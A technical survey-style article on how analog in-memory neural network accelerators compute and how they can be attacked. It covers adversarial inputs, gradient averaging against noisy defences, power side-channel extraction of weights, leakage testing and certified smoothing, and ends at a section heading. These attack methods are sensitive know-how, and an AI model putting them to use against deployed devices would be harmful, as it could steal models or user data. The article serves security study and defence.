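# Security of analog neural network accelerators and adversarial attacks on edge devices

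## How analog accelerators compute and how they can be attacked

An analog neural network accelerator is a chip that does a neural network's arithmetic with continuous currents, charges or light instead of logic gates that switch between 0 and 1. Most designs compute inside the memory that holds the network's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds to an input. This approach, called compute-in-memory (CIM), saves energy, which makes it attractive for edge devices such as cameras, sensors and vehicles. These devices run the network where the data is collected, with limited power and often where strangers can physically reach them.

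Anyone who holds an edge device can measure its supply current, disturb its voltage or open its package, and an analog array reacts to all of this differently from a digital one. The analog array's arithmetic is also slightly random. Some researchers have suggested that this randomness protects a network from inputs crafted to fool it, but this is still disputed.

### Computing where the weights are

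A neural network mostly computes matrix-vector products, in which each layer multiplies a list of input values by a table of weights and adds up the results. In a conventional computer, the weights sit in a separate memory chip, and the processor must fetch each one before it can multiply. *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, a doctoral dissertation from Karlsruhe (Sapui, 2026), cites analyses in which fetching one number from off-chip memory takes 100 to 500 times the energy of the operation performed on it. Elsewhere the dissertation puts the gap at one to two orders of magnitude, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but by either estimate fetching uses most of the energy.

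Users query a network far more often than developers train it, so inference, the running of a trained network, can account for more than 90% of the energy and cost at scale, according to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026). Analog designers therefore focus mostly on inference. They train the network on ordinary computers and then write the finished weights into the array.

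A crossbar does away with the fetching. It is a grid of row and column wires with a memory cell at each crossing, and the conductance of each cell (the inverse of its resistance, measured in siemens) stands for one weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage on its row. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that meet on a column wire add up. The current at the foot of column $j$ is therefore

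$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

which is one entry of the matrix-vector product.

In an example grid of two rows and two columns, the first row receives 0.2 V and the second 0.1 V. The cells in the first row have conductances of 10 and 40 microsiemens (µS), and those in the second row 30 and 20 µS. The first column collects 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 microamperes (µA), and the second 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 10 µA. All four multiplications happen at once. A tile on the IBM chip used for security experiments in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) has 256 rows and 256 columns, so it performs 65,536 multiplications in one step.

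Many of a network's weights are negative, but conductances cannot be. *Low-Rank-Based Approximate Computation with Memristors* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to store positive coefficients in one set of cells and negative coefficients in another, then subtract the two currents. If the two columns above form such a pair, the output is 5 − 10 = −5 µA, and the pair behaves like a single column with weights of −30 and +10 µS. IBM's chip uses four devices in each cell to store the positive and negative parts of one weight.

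Converters sit at both ends of the array, as in the circuit that *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) describes. Digital-to-analog converters (DACs) turn binary inputs into row voltages, and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) turn column currents back into numbers. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", where conversion takes more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. A chip could avoid most conversions by passing analog signals straight from layer to layer, but those signals would have to remain usable despite the errors of every layer. In practice, an analog accelerator is a hybrid. IBM's chip, for example, multiplies in the array and uses digital arithmetic for everything else.

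### Kinds of array

Resistive arrays can use several types of memory cell. In resistive RAM (RRAM), a voltage forms or breaks a conducting filament inside an insulating layer. In phase-change memory (PCM), a heat pulse switches a material between a glassy and a crystalline state, and mixtures of the two give intermediate conductances. Magnetic RAM (MRAM) stores its state in the relative orientation of two magnetic layers. This gives two resistance levels, so each cell holds one bit and a finer weight needs several cells. All three types keep their state without power. They are often called memristive devices, or memristors.

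The precision with which an RRAM or PCM cell can store a weight is less clear. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) gives a typical precision below 6 bits for both. This estimate may be biased low because the paper promotes a rival device, but Ulmann and colleagues also give 4 bits as an example of what designers program when they want well-separated levels.

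Charge-domain arrays instead add with capacitors and keep the weights in SRAM, the ordinary fast memory of digital chips, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, describe one such block with 256 rows and 32 logical columns of signed 6-bit weights. Each cell multiplies one bit of the input by one signed bit of a weight. The result is −1, 0 or +1, and the cell charges its capacitor to 0, 0.45 or 0.9 V respectively. If the capacitors are equal, the column settles at the average of these voltages, and its distance from the 0.45 V midpoint is proportional to the sum of the results. For example, four cells with results +1, +1, 0 and −1 sum to +1 and give 0.5625 V. Five physical columns hold the five magnitude bits of each weight, and the chip combines their outputs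 with binary weighting. An 8-bit input takes eight passes, lowest bit first, at 200 million passes a second. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues call charge-domain designs the most promising that today's factories can make, because they are linear and resist noise.

Digital compute-in-memory also keeps storage and arithmetic together, but it multiplies and adds with logic circuits, so its results are exact. It avoids device noise and needs no ADC, but it is still vulnerable to eavesdropping. *Digital in-memory compute for machine learning applications with input and model security* (Kochar and Ashok, 2025) describes a design with built-in protection against passive measurement of physical signals and probing of the memory bus.

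### Errors, and training for them

Engineers call any departure of the analog result from exact arithmetic a non-ideality. Programming error arises when the write circuit sets a cell to 38 µS instead of the intended 40. In the worked example, the second column would then deliver 9.6 µA instead of 10 until someone rewrote the cell. Read noise changes from one multiplication to the next, as charges move in and out of defects in the cell. Conductances also drift over hours and months, and repeated writing wears the cells out.

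The wiring also adds errors. Wires have resistance, so cells far from the voltage source receive less voltage than they should. Their capacitance slows and blurs the signal, and some current takes unintended "sneak" paths through neighbouring cells. The converters then round the result. A 4-bit ADC that covers 0 to 15 µA in steps of 1 µA would round the faulty 9.6 µA to 10 µA, hiding the error, whereas an 8-bit ADC over the same range would preserve most of it.

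An attacker who can send the same input many times can average out the read noise, but not the programming errors, which are fixed in that chip. Simulators differ in how they model these two kinds of error. *MemIntelli* (2025) describes the variation between devices and between cycles together, as random noise on an ideal conductance matrix, while Lammie and colleagues sample programming noise once and read noise repeatedly.

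These errors reduce accuracy unless they are addressed, usually through hardware-aware training, in which the developer exposes the network to simulated chip errors before deployment. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020) describes a version in which the software adds Gaussian noise, about as large as the chip's own error, to the weights whenever it computes the network's output. The software then uses the clean weights to calculate corrections and applies the corrections to those clean weights. Adding noise to the backward step, where the corrections are calculated, brought no further improvement. Over many rounds, the training settles on weights that can shift slightly without changing the network's answer.

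*Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks* (2022) made the simulated chip more detailed, adding 8-bit inputs, 10-bit outputs, read noise and the voltage drop along the wires. It left out drift because drift depends on time and the training loss does not. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to many network types and a broad set of non-idealities. Hardware-aware training recovers much of the lost accuracy, though not always all of it. After such training, the image classifier on IBM's chip still scored 84.31%, 4.11 points below its floating-point accuracy.

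Hardware-aware training also makes it harder to tell whether analog noise protects a network. A network trained under noise may resist manipulated inputs better on any hardware, so a fair test must also run the same retrained network on digital hardware.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the network gives a wrong answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the network in full and can compute how its error would respond to a small change in each input value. Starting from an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, PGD repeats the step

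$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\epsilon,\; x+\epsilon]}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives its slope with respect to each pixel. Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The clip then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to $\epsilon$. When brightness ranges from 0 to 1, a common choice of $\epsilon$ is 8/255, a change that a viewer hardly notices. If $\alpha$ is 2/255, a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image.

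An attack's success rate means little without $\epsilon$, the limit on how much the attacker can change the image, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image entirely. Lammie and colleagues set their upper limits by inspecting altered images to find the point where the true label changed.

The crossbar example shows why small input changes can be enough for an attack. The pair of columns had weights of −30 and +10 µS and an output of −5 µA. Suppose an attacker can shift each row voltage by at most 0.02 V and wants to raise the output. Lowering the first row to 0.18 V and raising the second to 0.12 V moves the output to −4.2 µA. This increase of 0.8 µA equals the voltage limit times the sum of the weights' magnitudes (0.02 × 40), so each additional input adds to it. With 256 rows and weights of magnitude 20 µS, shifts of the same size move the output by 102.4 µA. Random shifts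 of 0.02 V up or down would mostly cancel, typically changing the output by about 6.4 µA.

A network that tolerates random errors well can still fail when an attacker chooses the errors. Similarly, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) report in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that small random changes to stored weights rarely matter much, but 10 to 20 well-chosen bit flips can reduce a network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

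Analog noise might hinder an attacker by making the gradient inaccurate. PGD needs the gradient of the network running on the chip, but the chip's conductances differ from the weights in the developer's file and fluctuate from read to read. An inaccurate gradient is weak evidence that the network is robust, however, because a defence may hide the gradient (gradient masking) and leave the network just as easy to fool with attacks that don't use it. Careful tests therefore add black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs. Square and OnePixel, for instance, try out changes to the image without using a gradient. An attacker can also train a surrogate model to reproduce the target's answers, then run PGD on the surrogate.

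Such tests usually report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. If a network classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 340 of those, the rate is 40%. This measure excludes mistakes the chip makes without an attack, which matters when the analog version is less accurate than the digital one.

### What an attacker wants and what access it takes

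An attacker may want to cause wrong outputs, steal the model's weights or the user's inputs, or stop the device from working. The weights can take an expensive data set and a great deal of computing to produce, and the inputs may be private data such as medical scans. Lee and colleagues group these aims by the usual computer security property that each one threatens: integrity (correct outputs), confidentiality (secret weights and inputs), or availability (a device that responds when needed). How an attacker can pursue each aim depends on their access to the device.

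| Aim | With remote queries | With the device in hand | With a place in the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | Adversarial inputs made by trial and error or on a surrogate | Adversarial inputs tuned on the chip itself; voltage glitches | A hardware trojan that corrupts results on a rare trigger |
| The weights | A copy trained on the device's answers | Power measurements; probes on cells or converters | Readout while the maker programs or tests the chip |
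| The user's inputs | Power readings through a software interface or a neighbouring circuit on a shared chip | Current measurements at the supply pins | A trojan that leaks data |
| A broken device | A flood of requests | Repeated electrical stress on the cells | A trojan that drains the battery |

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture. If it stays inactive until a rare event triggers it, routine factory tests are likely to miss it.

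Published surveys classify attackers' access differently. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-Based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2024), which covers chips that classify radio signals, distinguishes supply-chain, physical and remote attacks, as well as hybrids, such as capturing one device to prepare remote attacks on others. It also describes a vulnerability specific to memristors. To program a cell accurately, the chip writes to it, reads its conductance through a high-resolution ADC and corrects any error, so an attacker who can observe the ADC during programming can read the weights. Ulmann and colleagues note that drift may force periodic recalibration. If a device in the field recalibrates using the same procedure, the weights are exposed again each time.

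Lee and colleagues sort attackers by the hardware they can access: the external memory and its bus, the accelerator chip itself, or the design before manufacture. If an analog chip stores all its weights on board, an attacker on the bus can steal much less, at least once the weights are loaded, so security depends more on protecting the chip itself. Sapui distinguishes an adversary with a laboratory and full possession of the chip, a tenant who shares the chip with the victim, and an insider in the supply chain.

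"White box" means something different in each setting. In work on adversarial inputs, it means knowing the network's weights. The radio survey also requires the ability to read individual conductances, and Sapui applies the term to an attacker who has the device on a laboratory bench. The difference hardly matters on a digital chip, which runs the same weights that are in the file, but an attacker who knows an analog chip's weight file perfectly still has only an approximate idea of the network it is running. A claim that an analog chip withstood a white-box attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of access the attacker had.

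In *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) reviewed work from January 2014 to June 2026 on brain-inspired chips and the memory devices they use. They complain that device researchers often report noise or robustness without stating what the attacker knows, can access or wants. They also recorded whether each study simulated or measured its hardware. They found many simulations of power leakage from in-memory and memristive designs, but few measurements on fabricated chips.

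### What differs from a digital chip

The weights in a resistive array stay in place and survive the loss of power. An attacker must disconnect a chip before opening its package, and Lee and colleagues single out non-volatile accelerators as especially exposed because the model is still there afterwards. SRAM normally loses its contents without power, although researchers have recovered them from general-purpose processors under special conditions. A disturbance that flips a magnetic cell also persists through every restart until someone rewrites the cell. *ROMER* (2026) considers language models that store their key-value cache, the running record of the text so far, as conductances in analog arrays. If those cells are non-volatile, traces of a user's conversation could remain after the session unless the chip erases them.

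Analog accelerators also leak information differently from digital chips. A digital chip's supply current depends largely on how many bits switch at a time, while the current in a resistive crossbar is part of the calculation. The two columns of the worked example draw a total of 15 µA, but they would draw 11 µA if the 40 µS cell held 20 µS instead. Subtracting one column from the other doesn't hide this change, because both columns still draw current. An observer at the supply pin sees only the total over all cells, blurred by the chip's power wiring, and it takes circuit theory and measurement to determine how much detail survives. The converters also leak information through their power consumption. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which neural networks used this leakage to read all 12 output bits of an unprotected commercial ADC with more than 99% accuracy.

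Variation between chips can help either attackers or defenders. Ulmann and colleagues stress that a developer cannot train a network once and copy its weights unchanged from one analog chip to the next, because each chip realises them differently. A thief who reads out one chip's conductances has the same problem, and an adversarial input tuned on one chip may work less well on another. *Safe, secure and trustworthy compute-in-memory accelerators* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the randomness of memory devices as a security opportunity. For example, a designer can use a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) to derive a chip-specific key from it. However, variation protects only against attacks that depend on the details of an individual chip. In the threat model of Wilhelmstätter and colleagues, the attacker studies a sample chip to learn the size of the array and the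 order in which it processes bits. These are the same on every copy, so the attacker then needs access only to the supply pins of the victim's device.

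## What circuit theory predicts about leakage and noise

It is easiest to calculate how much a resistive array's supply current reveals about individual weights when the crossbar is ideal, meaning that its wires have no resistance and its readout circuit keeps every column at 0 V.

### The power of an ideal crossbar

With its column at 0 V, a cell that passes a current of $G_{ij}V_i$ dissipates a power of $G_{ij}V_i^2$. All cells in a row share one voltage, so their conductances add:

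$$P = \sum_i V_i^2 S_i, \qquad S_i = \sum_j G_{ij}$$

The power depends on the weights only through the row sums $S_i$. In the two-by-two example, the first row (10 and 40 µS) and the second row (30 and 20 µS) each add up to 50 µS. With 0.2 V on the first row and 0.1 V on the second, the power is 0.2² × 50 + 0.1² × 50 = 2.5 microwatts (µW).

Swapping the two cells in the first row leaves the power at 2.5 µW but changes the column currents from 5 and 10 µA to 11 and 4 µA. The output of the pair therefore changes from −5 to +7 µA, so two networks can draw the same power while producing outputs of opposite sign.

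Sapui writes the power as the input vector times the conductance matrix times the input vector again. Taken literally, this shorthand would multiply the voltages of different rows together. But each cell in an ideal crossbar connects to only one row, so the power contains only the squares of the row voltages.

*Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks* (Merkel, 2022) uses the total current, which contains the same row sums weighted by $V_i$ instead of $V_i^2$. An attacker who applies a voltage to one row and grounds the others can divide the current by the voltage to get that row's sum. In the example, 0.2 V on the first row alone draws 10 µA, which gives 50 µS. Measuring every row of a 256-by-256 array takes 256 measurements and gives 256 sums, which are too few to determine the 65,536 individual conductances. Further power readings add no new equations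 because they depend only on the same sums.

An attacker who turns on one row at a time still needs a signal from each column, such as the power trace of its converter, to separate the cells in that row. With only the first row on, the two converters receive 2 and 8 µA, which correspond to conductances of 10 and 40 µS.

Row sums can still be useful to an attacker, depending on how the developer stores negative weights. Merkel assumes that one cell of each positive-negative pair sits near zero, because this draws the least power. The developer could store the example weights of −30 and +10 µS this way, with 0 and 30 µS in the first row and 10 and 0 µS in the second. The power would fall to 1.3 µW, but the array would leak more, because the row sums would now be 30 and 10 µS, the magnitudes of the weights. With many columns, each sum gives the total magnitude of the weights attached to one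 input, though not their signs. That total limits how strongly the input can affect the network's error, so it can help an attacker guess which pixels are worth altering.

### Switching bits and steady currents

Most methods for reading secrets from power consumption come from work on digital chips, where attackers estimate switching by counting bits. The Hamming weight of a number is how many of its bits are 1, and the Hamming distance between two numbers is how many bits differ. When a 4-bit register goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), all four bits flip, so the Hamming distance is 4, although the new value has a Hamming weight of only 1. If another 8 is then written, no bits flip and the register draws almost no extra power.

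In a crossbar, raising a cell's conductance from 40 to 41 µS adds 0.2 µA at 0.2 V, regardless of how many bits change in the weight file. The cell also draws its full current for each input, even if the input is the same as the previous one. A leakage model for the array therefore has to predict a continuous current from conductances and voltages. The digital model still applies to the rest of the chip, because the converters write their results into ordinary registers.

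Hamming models can work where the cells are binary, although Sapui argues that they fail to capture analog computation. In Sapui's own simulations of memory arrays that compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of an input byte and a stored key byte, a Hamming weight model narrowed the key to two candidates, the correct key and its bitwise complement, which produced equally strong correlations with opposite signs.

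### Averaging and the number of traces

Suppose a single trace, one recording of the supply current, has noise with a standard deviation of 8 µA. Changing the 40 µS cell to 20 µS lowers the total current by 4 µA, which is half the noise. If the attacker repeats the same input $N$ times and averages the traces, independent noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. After 100 repetitions the noise is 0.8 µA, and the 4 µA difference is five times as large.

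Averaging traces works because the weights stay in the same cells throughout. Sapui points out the irony that many designs block software from reading the weights but hold them still while an attacker measures them. Averaging does not remove disturbances that all the traces share, such as a slow change in temperature, and it reduces slowly drifting noise by less than the square root of the number of traces.

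Attackers can also use many different inputs. They guess part of the secret, calculate the power that this guess predicts for each input, and correlate the predictions with the traces. Sapui estimates the number of traces needed as

$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation for the correct guess and $z$ is the required confidence in standard deviations. The formula follows from the behaviour of chance correlations. Between $N$ unrelated pairs of values, the measured correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a real correlation stands $z$ deviations clear of chance once $\rho = z/\sqrt{N}$. For $z = 4.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the attacker needs 20.25 / 0.01, or about 2,000 traces. Halving the correlation to 0.05 raises this to about 8,100, four times as many.

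At a correlation of 0.1, the prediction explains only 1% of the variation in the traces. Correlation also ignores scale, which matters more for an analog array than for a digital chip. If only one row varies, guesses of 20 µS and 40 µS predict currents that rise and fall together, so both correlate equally well with the trace. The attacker also has to fit the size of the current, or compare guesses about several rows at once. The formula estimates how many traces it takes to detect a leak, but estimating a conductance to within 1 µS can take far more.

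### Testing a chip for leakage

A chip designer would like to know whether secrets leak without trying every possible attack. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, describe a statistical test that they developed for encryption chips and first presented in 2011. The tester places a small resistor in the supply line, records the voltage across it, and sorts the traces into two groups that differ in some sensitive value. Welch's t-test then compares the groups at every point in time:

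$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/N_A + s_B^2/N_B}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the average traces, and the denominator is the uncertainty in that difference, calculated from each group's standard deviation $s$ and number of traces $N$. Testers usually treat a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of leakage. If the groups' currents differ by 4 µA and the noise is 8 µA, $t$ reaches 4.5 on average at 162 traces per group. The test would still miss the leak about half the time at that size, and the tester needs about 300 traces per group to catch it 95% of the time.

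The threshold is high because a trace contains many points. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, equate 4.5 with a false-alarm rate of about 0.00001 per test. Over 10,000 independent points, a chip with no leak still has a roughly 10% chance of raising at least one alarm. Goodwill and colleagues therefore run the experiment twice and fail the chip only if both runs cross the threshold at the same point and in the same direction. They also recommend interleaving the two groups during recording, so that a gradual temperature change does not look like a leak. ISO 17825 adopted the same procedure but allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per test. At that rate, chance alone would produce matching alarms at about 12 of 10,000 points.

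A chip that passes Welch's t-test may still leak, since a larger sample or a different grouping might reveal a leak that the test missed. With enough traces, even a trivial difference becomes significant, so failing the test doesn't show that anyone can extract the secret. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, also warns that the test has limited quantitative meaning on its own.

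A common leakage test compares traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs. In an unprotected analog crossbar, the two groups will nearly always differ. This difference shows that the inputs affect the current, as the power equation already predicts, but it reveals little about the weights. A test for weight leakage would have to compare two sets of weights under identical inputs, and reprogramming the array between the two groups introduces new programming errors.

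### Noise and the attacker's gradient

Averaging is just as useful to an attacker who wants to fool the network. PGD uses the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and noise can flip that sign. If the true gradient for a pixel is 0.1 and the noise in each calculation has a standard deviation of 0.5, a single calculation gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 25 calculations raises this to 84%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

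Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this idea into a standard way of testing randomised defences, called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for one altered image that raises the network's average error over all the noise it might meet. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker runs the noisy network $K$ times and uses

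$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\xi[L(x,y,\xi)] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(x,y,\xi_k)$$

where $\xi_k$ stands for one draw of the noise. The mean squared error of this estimate is $V/K$, with $V$ the total variance of a single noisy gradient, as Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, set out.

A small $K$ can be enough. Athalye and colleagues used ten samples per step against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, and reduced its accuracy to 0% when each pixel could change by up to 0.031, about 8/255. Its inventors had tested it only with a single gradient step. Another defence randomly resized and padded the image. Its inventors had called an attack over all those variations computationally impossible, but EOT cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Seven of the nine defences in the study relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and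 one partly.

Like noise, the converters in analog chips can mask gradients. A 4-bit ADC with 1 µA steps gives the same output for 9.6 and 10.3 µA. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a naive PGD attack gets no direction from it. Athalye and colleagues get around this by keeping the rounding when they compute the output and replacing it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. They tested this method on a defence that converts each pixel into a string of zeros and ones. It reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the attack used by the defence's inventors.

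Three results suggest that a gradient is masked: a black-box attack beats a white-box one, a single-step attack beats a many-step one, or an attack with no limit on the change to the input fails. Researchers still use these checks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a randomised network kept 76.63% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks run here with expectation over transformation (EOT), and 81.81% under the black-box Square attack. The gradient attacks did more damage, as expected when the gradient is informative.

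How many samples an attacker needs depends on the noise. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that EOT has no advantage over plain PGD until the standard deviation of the noise reaches about 0.5. Weaker noise is therefore a poor defence, because the ordinary gradient is already good enough for the attack. Stronger noise makes it worthwhile to average gradients over several samples, and a test that uses too few can make the defence look stronger than it is. In tests of another randomised defence, *DRIFT* (2025) found that accuracy fell by about 19 points when the attacker went from 5 to 20 samples per step at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with 6.34 of those points lost between 10 and 20 samples.

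Ye and colleagues tried to make it harder for an attacker to average out noise. They started with an adversarially trained network that kept 46.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding random noise to its inputs without further training lowered this to 39.04%. After they trained small additional modules under the noise, the gradients for different noise draws pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and accuracy under attack rose to 69.99%. Adding an input filter raised it to 76.11%. Without the filter, the network lost accuracy as the attacker averaged more samples. The result with noise but no further training is closer to the case of a chip that happens to be noisy, although a chip's noise arises in the array, not in the image.

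Whether forcing an attacker to take more samples counts as protection depends partly on who the attacker is. Athalye and colleagues say it does not, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. That seems right for an attacker with a copy of the model and a data centre, but it is less convincing for one who can only query a slow device. Even so, query-only attackers can also average over repeated queries. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the Square attack used 5 or 10 queries where it would normally use one, and it reached a success rate of almost 80% against a defence that adds noise to the input. The paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the network's outputs, held up better under the same averaging.

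An attacker has no direct way to compute a gradient by running an analog accelerator's array backwards. They can instead estimate it by averaging over simulated noise in a digital model of the chip, or from the chip's own outputs. The simulation handles read noise well if the model is accurate. Programming errors are harder to handle because the simulation averages over possible chips, while the victim's chip has one specific set of errors. An attacker who can query that chip can learn the effect of those errors directly.

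### What randomized smoothing can certify

Noise can also support a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, and return the class that comes up most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The majority answer then cannot change for any alteration of the input smaller than

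$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is 0.32.

When the image shifts, the cloud of noisy copies around it shifts too. The proof relies on the old and new clouds mostly overlapping when the shift is small. In the worst case, the boundary between the two classes is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's shift. A shift of 0.2 then lowers the probability of the winning class from 0.9 to about 0.69, and it takes a shift of 0.32 to lower it to one half.

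The guarantee covers alterations up to a given Euclidean length, or radius, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. PGD usually limits each pixel separately. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. A radius of 0.32 covers a change of only about 1.5/255 to every value. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images correctly at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%.

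Certification is also slow. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. A plain majority vote needs far fewer copies but doesn't provide a certified radius.

An analog chip's own noise doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires Gaussian noise of known size that enters at the input, is independent for each input value, and is equally strong for every image. It also requires the system to take a vote. Programming errors don't qualify because they stay the same between votes and their effect depends on the input. A cell that is wrong by 1 µS shifts its column's current by 0.2 µA when the row is at 0.2 V, but by nothing when the row is at 0 V. Read noise does change between votes, and Lammie and colleagues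 treat its size as independent of the input, but it enters inside the network. Its strength may also vary, since *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes noise on real analog hardware that changes over time, for example with temperature.

A developer could still use smoothing with such a chip. The theorem holds even if the underlying classifier is random, so a processor could add the right Gaussian noise to each copy of the image before the chip classifies it. The guarantee would then come from the added noise, and it would hold only while the chip behaved as it did during certification, which drift makes uncertain. Classifying many copies would also use up some of the energy that analog computing saves.

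### Wires, supply lines and query limits

The power equation assumes wires with no resistance, but wire resistance matters more as the array grows. A row of 256 cells at 20 µS each has a combined resistance of 195 ohms, so ten ohms of wire at the start of the row would lower the row's apparent total conductance by about 5%. If the cells are linear, the total current still rises in proportion to each row voltage. Measuring one row at a time therefore still works, but each measurement combines the effects of cell conductance and wire resistance, which the attacker has to separate. Real cells are not perfectly linear, so the contributions of different rows no longer add exactly.

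The supply line blurs the signal before it reaches the probe. Capacitors on the chip and board deliver short bursts of current locally, and the external supply refills them more slowly. If a computation takes 5 nanoseconds and the supply responds over 50 nanoseconds, the current at the pin gets only about a tenth of the way to its new level before the computation ends. Sapui simulated this effect for the XOR attack on an RRAM array. The attack needed 111 traces without the supply network, 197 with it, and 211 with measurement noise added. By the trace formula, the increase from 111 to 197 corresponds to a correlation about a quarter lower. An attacker who can run the same input back to back loses less, because the capacitors cannot hide the average current over a long period.

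Other activity on the chip adds to the noise. If 256 rows with equal sums receive independent random inputs, each row accounts for 1/256 of the variance in the total current. Its correlation with the total is then 1/16, and detecting it takes about 5,200 traces even with a perfect probe. An attacker who knows all the inputs can avoid needing most of these traces by fitting all the rows together. Knowing all the inputs is realistic for the first layer of a network, but later layers take their inputs from earlier ones, so the attacker can neither choose those inputs freely nor calculate them without first recovering the earlier weights.

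All these estimates also assume that the attacker can query the device as often as they like. Goodwill and colleagues tell testers to collect no more traces than the device would let an attacker collect for one secret, and the same rule makes sense for an accelerator. At one image per second, 2,000 traces take just over half an hour. Measuring 256 row sums with 100 repetitions each takes about seven hours, long enough for the temperature, and perhaps the conductances, to change.

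## Simulated crossbars under adversarial inputs

In August 2020, research groups at Purdue and Yale both reported that the errors of a crossbar make a neural network harder to fool. Both groups simulated the hardware in software and had no physical chip. The researchers who soon extended or disputed the claim also used simulations.

### Building the simulation

These studies share a design. Researchers train an image classifier in the usual way, then replace each matrix-vector product with a software model of a crossbar. A large weight matrix doesn't fit in one array, so the software cuts it into tiles of, say, 64 by 64 cells and adds up the partial results. The researchers then craft adversarial images against either the exact digital network or the simulated crossbar, and count how many the crossbar version still classifies correctly.

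In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues at Purdue (2020) modelled arrays of RRAM cells. Their circuit simulations included the resistance of the wires, the voltage source and the readout, and how a cell's conductance changes with voltage. They then trained a small neural network on the results to predict each column's current from the voltages and conductances.

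They measured the error of an array by its non-ideality factor, the average shortfall in output current as a fraction of the correct value. Their most distorted array had 64 rows and 64 columns, with cells of 100 kilohms in their most conductive state. Its factor was 0.26, so a column that should deliver 10 µA would deliver about 7.4 µA. A 32-by-32 array of the same cells had a factor of 0.14, and a 64-by-64 array of 300-kilohm cells had a factor of 0.07. Larger arrays and more conductive cells push more current through the wiring, so more of the voltage is lost there.

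This model always produces the same output for the same voltages and conductances. Roy and colleagues therefore tested a fixed distortion, although people often describe the result as protection by analog noise. Averaging over many runs, the standard way to counter read noise, does not remove this distortion, so an attacker needs a good model of it instead.

### An attacker who ignores the crossbar

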